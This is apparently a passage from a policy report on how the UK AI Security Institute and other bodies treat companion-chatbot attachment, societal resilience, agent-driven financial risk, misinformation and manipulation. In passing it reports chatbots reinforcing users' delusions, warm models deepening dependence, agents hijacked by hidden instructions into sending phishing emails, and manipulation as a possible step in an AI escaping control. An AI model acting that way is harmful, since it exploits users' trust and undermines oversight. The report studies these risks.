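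The AI Security Institute (AISI) studied a Reddit forum about Character.AI, a popular companion service, to find out what happens when users lose access. The forum had about 2.5 million members and normally received around 33 posts an hour. During an outage on 10 June 2025, the rate rose more than thirtyfold. AISI reported that many posts made during outages described symptoms of withdrawal such as anxiety, depression and restlessness. Some users said they were sleeping badly or neglecting their responsibilities, and some asked other members for support.

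A thirtyfold increase is roughly 1,000 posts an hour. Even if each came from a different person, those people would make up only about 0.04% of the forum's members. The other members may have been just as upset without posting, or may not have noticed the outage. Customers also complain when a bank's app or an online game stops working, and AISI reports no comparison with such an outage. Researchers cannot tell from a post whether its writer lost sleep or was already anxious before using the service. The posts show that some users experience something they describe as withdrawal, but not how many do or whether the chatbot caused it.

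### The four-week trial

AISI's trial is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled how the chatbot behaved. They used Llama 3.1, an open model that they could alter internally. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers while it works on a reply. Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector, another list of numbers, which makes the model more relationship-seeking when they add it to the model's own numbers:

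altered internal state = original internal state + λ × steering vector

With λ (lambda) above zero, the model joked, claimed feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. Below zero, it was formal and impersonal, which the researchers call relationship-avoiding. They used five settings from −1 to 1. The vector kept working when simulated users asked the model to change its manner, whereas users can talk a model out of a simpler instruction to "be friendly".

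Participants were randomly assigned a setting, a topic (personal matters or British policy), and a chatbot that either could or could not remember earlier sessions. They talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

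The table gives the difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Difference, in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, average over the month | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
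| Seeing it as a friend and not a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI systems are conscious or have feelings | +4.9 |

Participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding models in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth, a month later, partly because they came to find the relationship-avoiding models more engaging. But their sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all the models, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks went by, so their growing attachment did not reflect a deepening relationship.

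Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a daily routine that paid £12 an hour. Losing the paid routine could explain some of the rise, but not the difference between the models, because everyone received the same pay.

Attachment peaked when the chatbot's warmth was set to a λ of about 0.5 and was lower at the maximum setting, perhaps because people found a chatbot that claimed lived experiences unsettling. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median model released in 2025 matched a λ of 0.28. If the trend has continued, commercial chatbots have been moving towards the setting that produces the most attachment.

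#### Farewells and signs of dependence

At the end, participants could leave or stay to say goodbye to the chatbot without extra pay. After a month of conversations, 44% stayed, compared with about 28% of people who had only one session. Those who said goodbye also reported much more sadness at the end of the week's conversations, so they probably stayed not only out of politeness.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that participants were not randomly assigned to one session or a month of sessions, so the two groups may have differed from the start. On average, participants were about as likely to say goodbye to a relationship-avoiding model as to a relationship-seeking one. The farewells are therefore better evidence that people get attached to a chatbot they use regularly than that a warm manner causes the attachment.

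The researchers then looked for individuals whose sadness at the end of each week was rising while their enjoyment was falling, and 23% of participants fitted this pattern. It would be a mistake to read this as 23% becoming dependent, since a small change in each rating was enough to qualify. The pattern was also common among people who talked to impersonal models. To isolate the effect of the chatbot's behaviour, the researchers calculated a figure that doctors use for the side effects of drugs:

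number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people exposed to a relationship-seeking model rather than a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person showed the pattern. When participants discussed personal topics with a relationship-seeking model, which is closest to real companionship, there was one extra person for every 11 exposed. Their risk was about 27%, compared with roughly 18% among people who discussed policy with an impersonal model.

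#### Lasting wellbeing

Conversations with relationship-seeking models improved people's mood slightly more at the time, but this advantage shrank over the month. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after the trial. The relationship-seeking models made no detectable difference to emotional or social health, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but a very small average effect over four weeks.

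Participants who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. They did no worse than people who had only one session, while the policy group did better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent on something better for them. That comparison again relies on groups that were not randomly assigned.

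Most of these results rely on people's reports of their own feelings. Someone who has spent a month with a friendly chatbot may say they are attached to it because of how the questions are worded, or may fail to recognise a habit that is harming them. The researchers also set the number and length of the sessions, so they could not observe the behaviour that matters most in dependence, such as whether participants would have talked for five hours a night or cancelled plans with friends to do so. A trial of this size could easily miss a serious harm that affects one user in 10,000.

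### Evidence of benefit and of severe harm

Chatbots can help people, at least for a while. A 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues found that a chatbot designed for therapy reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety compared with being on a waiting list. AISI's trial tested a general-purpose model on the general population, so it does not contradict this finding. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a research summary on an app developer's website, reports experiments in which people's loneliness fell about as much after a brief chat with an AI companion as after a conversation with a human.

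The longer studies are less encouraging. Moen also describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. If each leads to the other, chatbots could bring short-term relief but make people lonelier over time. But the study was not a randomised trial, so neither link is certain to be causal.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The reduction in loneliness lasted at least two weeks after they resumed using AI. Participants knew which group they were in, and some of the improvement may have come from taking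 part in a challenge.

The result is surprising because the participants were not looking for companionship; 84% said they used AI mostly for productivity. Some said that without it they had asked other people for help. A chatbot may therefore make people lonelier simply by answering questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague or a neighbour. This harm doesn't require attachment to the chatbot, so making chatbots less friendly might do little to prevent it.

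Estimates of how many users are strongly attached to chatbots differ widely. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people. The 23% in AISI's trial is about 150 times as high, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI looked for signs of attachment in what users wrote, so it probably missed people who didn't write about their feelings, whereas AISI counted people whose ratings had moved in a worrying direction. Neither figure estimates how many people are clinically dependent on a chatbot.

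Some users have come to severe harm, but it is harder to establish what caused it. Families have sued chatbot companies after the deaths of young users. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. The researchers studied users who were already delusional, so their results show how chatbots can make a crisis worse, but not how often they start one. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026), published in October, describes a paper linking extensive chatbot use to psychological harm and suicide. Not all such cases involve dependence, because a chatbot can encourage a delusion in someone who has no affection for it.

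### The security reason and the health reason

A government institute could study attachment to chatbots for security reasons, because it leaves people open to manipulation, or for health reasons, because it may harm users. The choice affects whether the subject belongs in AISI's remit, which covers threats to security much more clearly than threats to wellbeing.

AISI's research agenda relies mainly on the security reason, as does the opening of its overview of research on human influence, where the examples include extremist groups that use AI to recruit more people. Gausen gives both reasons, arguing that influence over humans could be one step in a model's escape from control and citing reported suicides. AISI's Trends Report relies on the health reason, citing "recent high-profile cases of harm" and the need for safeguards.

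The security reason makes sense in principle, because people are more willing to take advice from someone they feel close to. Some scammers spend weeks building trust for this reason. Kirk and colleagues warn that experiments on political persuasion may underestimate the danger because most test a single conversation between strangers. Users also tell chatbots a great deal. In AISI's trial, participants' comfort with sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100 across all the models, including the impersonal ones. A hostile state that ran a popular companion app, or a criminal who broke into one, would have both its users' trust and the private information they had shared.

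But AISI has not yet shown that attachment makes people easier to manipulate. The trial tested this by having the chatbot discuss moral dilemmas with participants every week and talk to them about donating part of a £5 bonus to charity. If people with relationship-seeking models changed their views or donated more, that would be direct evidence for the security reason, but Kirk and colleagues left those results for a separate paper.

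Other evidence gives the security reason little support. In the field experiment on basic income, Velez and colleagues let people use the chatbot for four weeks to build familiarity and trust before the hidden persuasion began, but the persuasion still barely changed their opinions. However, the chatbot did not try to befriend people, and it rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. The Autonomy Institute found that only one in four young people trusted their AI companion "completely" or "quite a bit". Such trust may matter less than affection, since people sometimes do things for friends whose judgement they doubt.

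The research agenda therefore relies on the security reason more than the evidence so far supports. There is more direct evidence for the health reason, but it fits AISI's criteria less well. The gravest harms affect a small share of users and do not threaten national security. Doctors can treat the people affected, and consumer regulators can investigate the products, as they have in the US inquiry into companion chatbots. AISI's resilience team nevertheless lists emotional dependence among its priorities, and its looser criteria require only serious harm that current AI enables. The health reason is enough to meet those criteria, and AISI could say so instead of presenting a concern about users' wellbeing as a matter of security.

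### Whether the harm depends on frontier models

One objection to AISI's involvement is that companion products do not need frontier models. ELIZA impressed users with only a few rules. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the model in AISI's own trial was far smaller than the leading systems. Ordinary people still grew attached to it in sessions of ten minutes or less.

Most people in AISI's survey who had sought emotional support from AI had used general-purpose assistants. Of this group, 68% had used an assistant such as ChatGPT and only 5% a product designed for companionship, which is about 22% and fewer than 2% of all the adults surveyed. Vera's companion was a customised version of an assistant that most people use for work. AISI already works with the companies that make these assistants, so it can raise a problem with them before a model reaches the public.

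The reply is right about how many people each kind of product reaches, but it doesn't address how strongly they are attached. Kirk and colleagues cite 2023 figures showing that Character.AI users spent about four times as long on the service as ChatGPT users spent on ChatGPT. People mostly use general-purpose assistants for purposes other than companionship. In a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations cited by Zhao and colleagues, relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages. A small number of companion apps could therefore account for a large share of the severe cases. AISI is also funding research on the design of AI companions, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Researchers at Trinity’s AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant*.

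The reply also fails to show capability coupling. People confide in frontier models, but they might confide at least as much in weaker ones. Kirk and colleagues varied how relationship-seeking a single model was while keeping its ability nearly the same, and that alone changed how attached people became. A test for coupling would instead compare weak and strong models that are equally warm. More capable models might well be easier to bond with, since they can follow a long conversation and remember more of it, but AISI has published no such comparison.

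The evidence so far suggests that attachment depends more on how often people use a chatbot and how its developer trains it to behave than on how capable it is. Developers can change the training. AISI's researchers used 100 prompts and an AI grader to score the behaviour of 100 models, without recruiting any participants. The institute could run the same test on each new model before release at very little cost, and the developer would learn whether a new version had become more relationship-seeking before millions of people got used to it.

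## Societal resilience: studying what society can withstand

Researchers can study persuasion or attachment by having a model talk to volunteers and measuring how the volunteers change. To study societal resilience, they have to examine how much disruption the people and systems that depend on AI could withstand. The same faulty model might cause a day of delays at a hospital where staff still practise working without it, but deaths at one where they don't.

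The damage from a software failure depends heavily on the people and systems exposed to it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed computers around the world. CrowdStrike could have found the fault by testing the update, but not how many airlines and hospitals would install it within hours, or how long each would take to recover. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, cites the failure in *Agents of change* to argue that banks must be able to recover quickly as well as defend themselves. Breeden also asks whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions in an emergency, as a Ukrainian programme has planned for since 2022. That would help after a cyberattack by AI agents, a power cut or a missile strike. Many of the best resilience measures work whatever the cause, so designing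 them may take little knowledge of AI.

### From testing a model to tracking its use

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release to find out what they could do. Its Societal Resilience team, which set out its plans in July 2025, works mostly after release. AISI describes four steps in the team's work. The team finds out who uses frontier AI and for which tasks, including uses that nobody approved or that developers did not expect. It studies which groups and systems are most vulnerable, and how harms to individuals could grow into a wider crisis. It also develops indicators to track these risks, and tests possible remedies, from technical safeguards to policy changes.

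In its research agenda, the AI Security Institute plans to combine data with interviews, case studies and field observation, because usage figures alone are not enough. A hospital's accounts may show that it bought an AI system, but not whether nurses check the system's output. The institute concentrates on sectors that matter most to people's lives, especially where people may encounter AI without being able to control or consent to it.

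The team justifies this approach by appealing to history, claiming that the greatest risks usually come from deployment, but it gives no examples. The CrowdStrike failure would be a good one, because the damage depended on how many organisations relied on the same software. Biological weapons don't fit the claim well, since a single attacker with a capable enough model could cause a disaster even if nobody else used it. The argument is convincing for harms that require many users, but it doesn't justify less testing for harms that a single user could cause.

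The team has four priorities. Fraud and emotional dependence mainly harm individuals, while financial instability and critical overreliance concern whole systems. Critical overreliance means that people depend so heavily on AI to run energy grids, supply chains or telephone networks that its failure could cause widespread breakdowns.

Overreliance is more dangerous if many organisations depend on the same model. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), an AISI study, points out that many agents run on the same underlying models, so one bad update could make them fail together in several industries. Britain has a partial remedy in finance, where the Treasury can place a technology supplier under the oversight of financial regulators by designating it a "critical third party". But the Treasury had not yet designated any supplier, according to *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial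 services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter to a parliamentary committee that had asked why the process was so slow.

### What AISI has funded and published

AISI began funding outside research on resilience before it announced its own resilience team. It opened its Systemic AI Safety Grants in October 2024 and named the winners the following April. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, more than 300 groups applied. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose 20. Each project could receive up to £200,000, so the grants totalled at most £4 million.

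In one project, the Health and Safety Executive's research centre and a partner studied AI in high-hazard industries. The University of Nottingham studied how to investigate AI failures and learn from them, and a team at Leeds examined how AI agents that run telecoms networks might cooperate. Other projects looked at the use of agents in judges' decisions, the privacy risks of wearable AI devices, and AI risk training for union members.

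A second programme, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 with £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Resilience was one of its four priority areas, alongside safeguards, control and alignment. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page listed grants of £50,000 to £200,000 per project for universities and non-profits. If every grant were the maximum, the fund would pay for only 25 projects across all four areas.

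The team and its priorities still appear to be in place, though AISI has published little about them recently. Its largest resilience study, on the tools that AI agents use, came out in March 2026. In May AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on societal resilience, and in June it still listed the subject among its research areas. It has not announced that it is closing the team or replacing its priorities. But the partnership announcement is the last post clearly about resilience on AISI's list, which runs to late October.

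Finance is the priority with the clearest signs of continuing work, because AISI has a partner there, the Bank of England. In April 2026 Breeden told Parliament that the Bank was working closely with AISI on the risks that frontier AI agents could pose to financial stability. Overreliance has received much less attention, even though it is first on the team's list of priorities and could cause some of the worst failures. Judging by titles and summaries, AISI has not published a post mainly about it.

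### Counting the tools that let agents move money

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a tool to do something like pay a bill. Developers often publish such tools in programs called MCP servers, after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Many of these servers are public, so researchers can see what developers are equipping agents to do without reading private conversations.

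For its December 2025 Trends Report, the AI Security Institute collected 27,899 listings and identified more than 1,000 finance-related servers. It used an AI model, with human review, to sort these servers into five levels of autonomy. Servers at the top two levels let an agent take actions such as transferring assets or trading, while others only let it read or analyse data. The top two levels' share of new releases grew between December 2024 and July 2025, most sharply in the final month.

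Stein extended the analysis to every kind of tool and continued it to February 2026. The study covered 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers, excluding duplicates and irrelevant entries. Tools for taking action, such as editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many of these servers handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse.

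The number of payment servers grew 34-fold while the total number of public tools grew 36-fold, so the increase in payment servers seems to reflect general growth. Stein finds that high-stakes financial jobs have more action tools than the pattern across other occupations would predict, but that pattern is very weak and explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations.

Servers have also become much easier to write. The share of new servers that showed signs of help from an AI coding agent rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% by February 2026. When a developer can write a payment server in an afternoon, the number of servers can rise quickly even if few people want to use them.

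Download figures partly indicate demand, but Stein could find them for only about a fifth of the servers. A download shows only that someone installed a server, not that an agent ever paid for anything with it. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The count misses private tools inside banks, which may matter more to financial stability than anything on a public website. It also misses agents that log in to accounts through an ordinary web browser, and these general-purpose tools are becoming more popular.

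The counts are more useful as an early warning. Someone published an unofficial server for Google Calendar in December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their own chatbots four and eight months later. A regulator that had noticed a similar rise in payment tools would have had time to ask banks what they were planning. Stein proposes measuring the danger itself by tracking agents' share of all transactions, whether those transactions cluster at certain times, and whether agents tend to act together. Banks, exchanges and payment companies hold most of that information, so AISI would need help from financial regulators to get it.

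### How sensible decisions can add up to a crash

A market can crash even when every participant behaves sensibly. Suppose several investors each tell an AI agent to sell a share if its price falls by a certain amount, to avoid larger losses. One agent's sale lowers the price slightly, which may trigger a second agent's sale. That sale lowers the price further and may trigger a third. Each agent has followed its instructions, and testing any one of them alone would reveal no fault.

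How far the price falls depends on how similar the agents' rules are. In an invented example, 100 agents hold the same share, and each sale lowers its price by 0.1% of the starting price. In the first market the agents' selling points are spread evenly between falls of 0% and 20%, so each further fall of 1% makes five more agents sell. Their sales lower the price by another 0.5%, and this feedback of 0.5 determines the total fall:

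total fall = outside shock ÷ (1 − feedback)

Bad news that lowers the price by 2% therefore causes a total fall of 4%. If the feedback were 1 or more, each round of selling would cause another at least as large, and the price would keep falling until the agents had nothing left to sell or buyers stepped in.

In the second market, all 100 agents run on the same model, read the same news and sell after a 2% fall.

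| Fall caused by bad news | Total fall with varied agents | Total fall with identical agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 1.9% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 4% | 12% |

The market with identical agents is calmer before it crashes, so a regulator who watched only daily price movements would think it the safer of the two. To see the danger, the regulator would have to know how the agents would react to a fall in prices before one happens, which simulations can help to estimate.

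The example leaves out buyers, who in a real market may step in when a share looks cheap. But the same mechanism could affect a bank if agents that manage household savings all withdrew money at the first sign of trouble. Agents could empty their owners' accounts within minutes. In an ordinary bank run, people take time to hear the news and decide what to do, and some never act.

It is less clear that frontier AI would make such runs more likely. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine-learning algorithms already account for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other large markets. The researchers compared two types of AI in a simulated investment fund that could fail if too many investors left. Each agent had to decide whether to stay invested or take its money out.

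The first type of agent used Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error. These agents all withdrew, even when the fund was strong enough to survive. An agent that stayed in a failing fund got nothing, whereas one that left always got a small return. Each failure during training made staying look worse, and agents that had learned to leave stopped finding out when it was safe to stay.

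The second type was language models, which reasoned from a written description of the situation. They never withdrew when the fund was strong. When it was middling, their choices became unpredictable, because either choice made sense depending on what the others did. Identical models given the same instructions made different predictions about what the others would do. Giving each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund made their predictions more alike, and they then acted together.

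In this experiment, the newer technology was less prone to runs than the older one. This is evidence against the simple claim that financial instability grows as models become more capable. But the simulation was a simplified game without the rumours, borrowed money and falling prices of a real crisis. Still, the experiment shows that the type of AI affects whether a run occurs, so someone who understands how models behave could help a central bank predict one.

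There is no sign yet that AI agents have caused such a crisis. In her April letter, Breeden wrote that financial firms had not adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system, though she expected the risk to grow, possibly fast. In June she said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to learn which features of agents lead to herding. The Bank may then consider safeguards such as an automatic halt to trading across a whole market.

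Breeden's more immediate worry is cyberattacks, and here too the Bank relies on AISI's tests. Instability caused by AI agents would easily be severe enough to belong in AISI's remit, since millions of people can lose their jobs or savings in a banking crisis. But the Bank has the legal powers and much better access to financial firms, so it makes sense for the Bank to lead and for AISI to supply knowledge of the agents.

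### Misinformation research after ministers ruled out speech

The Challenge Fund also paid for a study by the University of Westminster and Full Fact, the charity that had criticised AISI's change of name. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* examines 112 examples of false or misleading content that AI had created or altered, including fake videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements by chatbots. The examples circulated between January 2025 and March 2026, and people in Britain saw them tens of millions of times.

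The researchers judged 94 of the 112 items substantively false or misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. They then used a model from an earlier four-year project to assess whether each item could lead to specific harms, such as violence, financial loss or damage to health. They found substantive potential for harm in 46 items and little or none in the other 66. At least 48 items were therefore substantively false or misleading but unlikely to cause any of these harms. This finding is useful for resilience work because an organisation that tried to counter every falsehood would spend much of its effort on content that does little damage.

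Full Fact describes the collection as a snapshot, so 41% is not an estimate of the share of AI misinformation that is dangerous. The figure also includes items that could cause harm, whether or not anyone acted on them. Because the sample contains only AI content, it cannot show whether the same falsehoods would have done less damage if made with ordinary editing software.

AISI paid for this research after Kyle had ruled out a focus on freedom of speech, so it evidently did not think he had ruled out misinformation as a subject. The fund opened less than three weeks after his announcement and asked for proposals that fitted AISI's remit. In April 2025 AISI also awarded one of its systemic grants to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to study how disinformation during security incidents could lead to public disorder.

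The two decisions are compatible if Kyle's exclusion covers what people may say but not how false content affects them. That distinction is easy to apply to a fake investment video or a bogus cure. It is harder to apply to two of the eight kinds of harm in Full Fact's study, which concern public attitudes to climate issues and wider social and political attitudes. A researcher who counts a false claim as harmful because of the political views it encourages has to decide which changes in opinion are harmful, and many people would call that a judgement about speech.

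Paying an outside charity puts some distance between the government and such judgements, though public money still pays for them. But AISI had already assessed the truth of political claims in its own persuasion experiments. As with persuasion, Kyle's exclusion seems to limit what AISI can recommend more than what it can study.

### Whether resilience has a limit

A sceptic could object that resilience has no natural limit as a research topic. Once people use AI in schools, courts, hospitals and shops, almost every social problem involves AI in some way, and almost any of them could weaken society. AISI's grants give this objection some support, because it is hard to name a single danger that links wearable devices, judges' decisions and training for union members, apart from the use of AI.

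The team would answer that it studies only serious harms that it can feasibly track and reduce. These criteria exclude some subjects, such as minor annoyances and slow cultural changes that nobody knows how to measure. But they would not exclude software that wrongly denied disabled people their benefits because of their ethnicity, since the harm to each person could be serious and researchers could measure the bias as easily as in a hiring tool. Ministers had to rule out bias separately, which suggests that severity and feasibility are not enough to define the remit.

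The team also says government has a unique role in studying questions others might neglect. This does little to limit what the team could study, because every part of public life has neglected questions.

Money is a firmer limit. AISI had to turn down more than nine in ten applicants for its systemic grants, and it could have spent at most about 6% of one year's budget on the winners. Funding grants on many subjects also distracts AISI less than having its own team cover them would, because the recipients already know about hospitals or telephone networks. But a budget limits only how many subjects AISI can take on and doesn't help it choose among them.

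The test of capability coupling gives better guidance if a topic passes only when knowing how advanced models behave changes the answer. Financial instability passes, because different kinds of AI produced different results in the same simulated fund. Overreliance passes where the danger is that many systems built on one model will fail together. A study of wearable cameras and bystanders' privacy passes only if better models make it much easier to identify people from the pictures. Full Fact's study mostly fails the test, since a fact-checker can usually judge the harm a fake video might do without knowing which model produced it. The study may still be worth funding, but another public body could fund it just as well.

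## Where the United States, the European Union and AI companies draw the line

AISI studies all four boundary harms, but other bodies focused on advanced models have chosen differently. Its American counterpart covers only one kind of persuasion. The European Union's rules for AI developers name manipulation but leave fraud and emotional dependence to case-by-case assessment. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own list five months later.

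### The American centre and the consumer regulator

The US government's AI testing body has changed its name twice since mid-2025. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

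The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit is to evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Fraud is missing because American officials do not count ordinary crime as a matter of national security. It is nonetheless a more demonstrable risk than biological weapons, because criminals already use AI to defraud people.

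The centre's remit covers persuasion only when the AI system is foreign. It assesses "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' systems. A Chinese chatbot that nudged American voters towards Beijing's view of Taiwan would qualify, but an American chatbot used by a domestic campaign to win votes would not, even if it persuaded more people. When the centre evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it found that they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. It did not test whether the models' answers changed readers' opinions, which is what AISI measures.

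In the same evaluation, the centre gave AI agents hidden malicious instructions in a simulated environment, and some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails. The centre treated this as a weakness in the agents' security and did not study how well the emails would deceive people. Judging by the summaries in NIST's list of the centre's publications, none is mainly about fraud, voter persuasion or companion chatbots. The list includes draft guidance on how to measure uplift, open for comment until February 2027, and researchers could apply such methods to crime as easily as to weapons.

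In March 2026 the centre's chief of staff presented five focus areas: adoption of AI across the US economy, an international environment that favours American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). Most of these are about the AI industry's success, and only secure deployment has much to do with harm to the people who use the industry's products.

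In the United States, scams and emotional attachment to chatbots come under a different agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. It opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025 (Loeb & Loeb, *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*, 2025). The FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from users' engagement, how they approve chatbot characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. It issued the orders under a power to demand information for studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose.

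AISI has no such power, but it ran its trial on adults, whereas the FTC's inquiry concentrates on children and teenagers. In its orders, the FTC also asks companies about tests they have already chosen to run. If a company never compared a warm chatbot with an impersonal one, the FTC will not learn from its answers how much the warmth matters.

The FTC has since moved towards frontier risk. In September 2026 it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026), and in October it issued subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). So the US consumer regulator now looks into the safety of frontier models, while the country's security body does not deal with consumer harms.

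### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The European Union regulates developers by law. Under its AI Act, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risk", and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises them. A risk is systemic in the Act's sense if it meets three conditions:

- It is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.
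- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale as other companies build on the model.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies instructions for complying with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and signatories get a simpler way of showing that they comply. OpenAI and Google both signed. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

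The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, when aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It therefore covers the targeted persuasion of even one well-placed official.

Fraud is not one of the four risks. A signatory must also look for other systemic risks from its own model, so fraud could still qualify, but it would be hard to show that fraud is specific to the most advanced models, as the first condition requires. In AISI's test, the model that helped would-be fraudsters most was small enough to run on a laptop. Fraud against AI agents that handle payments is more likely to meet this condition, because people will trust capable agents with more money. A scam that targeted many people with personalised deception might also count as harmful manipulation, though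 the definition seems aimed at propaganda.

Emotional dependence is closer to being covered. The code gives public mental health as an example of what signatories should consider when they look for further risks. Dependence can easily have a significant impact because hundreds of millions of people use the leading chatbots. But it may fail the capability condition for the same reason as fraud, because people also grow attached to weak models. A company could make that argument for leaving dependence out of its assessment, and to rebut it the AI Office would need evidence that nobody has yet published.

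The code also treats a risk as more likely to be systemic if it grows with capability or with the number of users, develops quickly, has knock-on effects, or causes harm that is difficult to reverse. Wide use therefore counts in favour of inclusion under the code, whereas AISI's Trends Report sets aside harms that are not closely tied to capability. This strengthens the case for including overreliance on AI in essential services, and the code's examples also mention critical infrastructure. However, the code is addressed to developers, who can make a model more reliable and report serious incidents but have little say in whether a hospital keeps its paper records.

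### Opposite decisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company must measure before releasing a model. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium persuasion risk in 2024. In April 2025 it published a new version that dropped persuasion.

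OpenAI explained that it would instead address persuasion through the Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave; restrictions on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. The new framework also set five criteria for a tracked category. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible at that scale or cost without frontier AI), and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

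Persuasion fits the last criterion poorly because opinions can change back. In AISI's follow-up, most of the effect of AI conversations had faded within months. An election result is much harder to undo, though. If a hostile state used AI to tip a close election, voters might return to their old opinions within months, but the government they elected could stay in office for years.

OpenAI's substitutes also don't measure what the test they replaced measured. A ban on political campaigning works against customers whom OpenAI catches, and an investigation begins after someone has misused the product. Unlike AISI's comparison of two versions of GPT-4o, neither shows whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one.

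In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. These tests are outside the framework, so OpenAI is treating dependence as an ordinary product safety problem rather than a catastrophic risk. It still has to assess harmful manipulation for the European market because it signed the EU code.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. A model reaches the new level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. DeepMind said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people, and described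 its approach as exploratory. It published its first results under the new level in November 2025, concluding that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it.

Although their lists differ, both companies require the harm to be severe. DeepMind, however, does not require it to be immediate or impossible to repair.

### How DeepMind measures harmful manipulation

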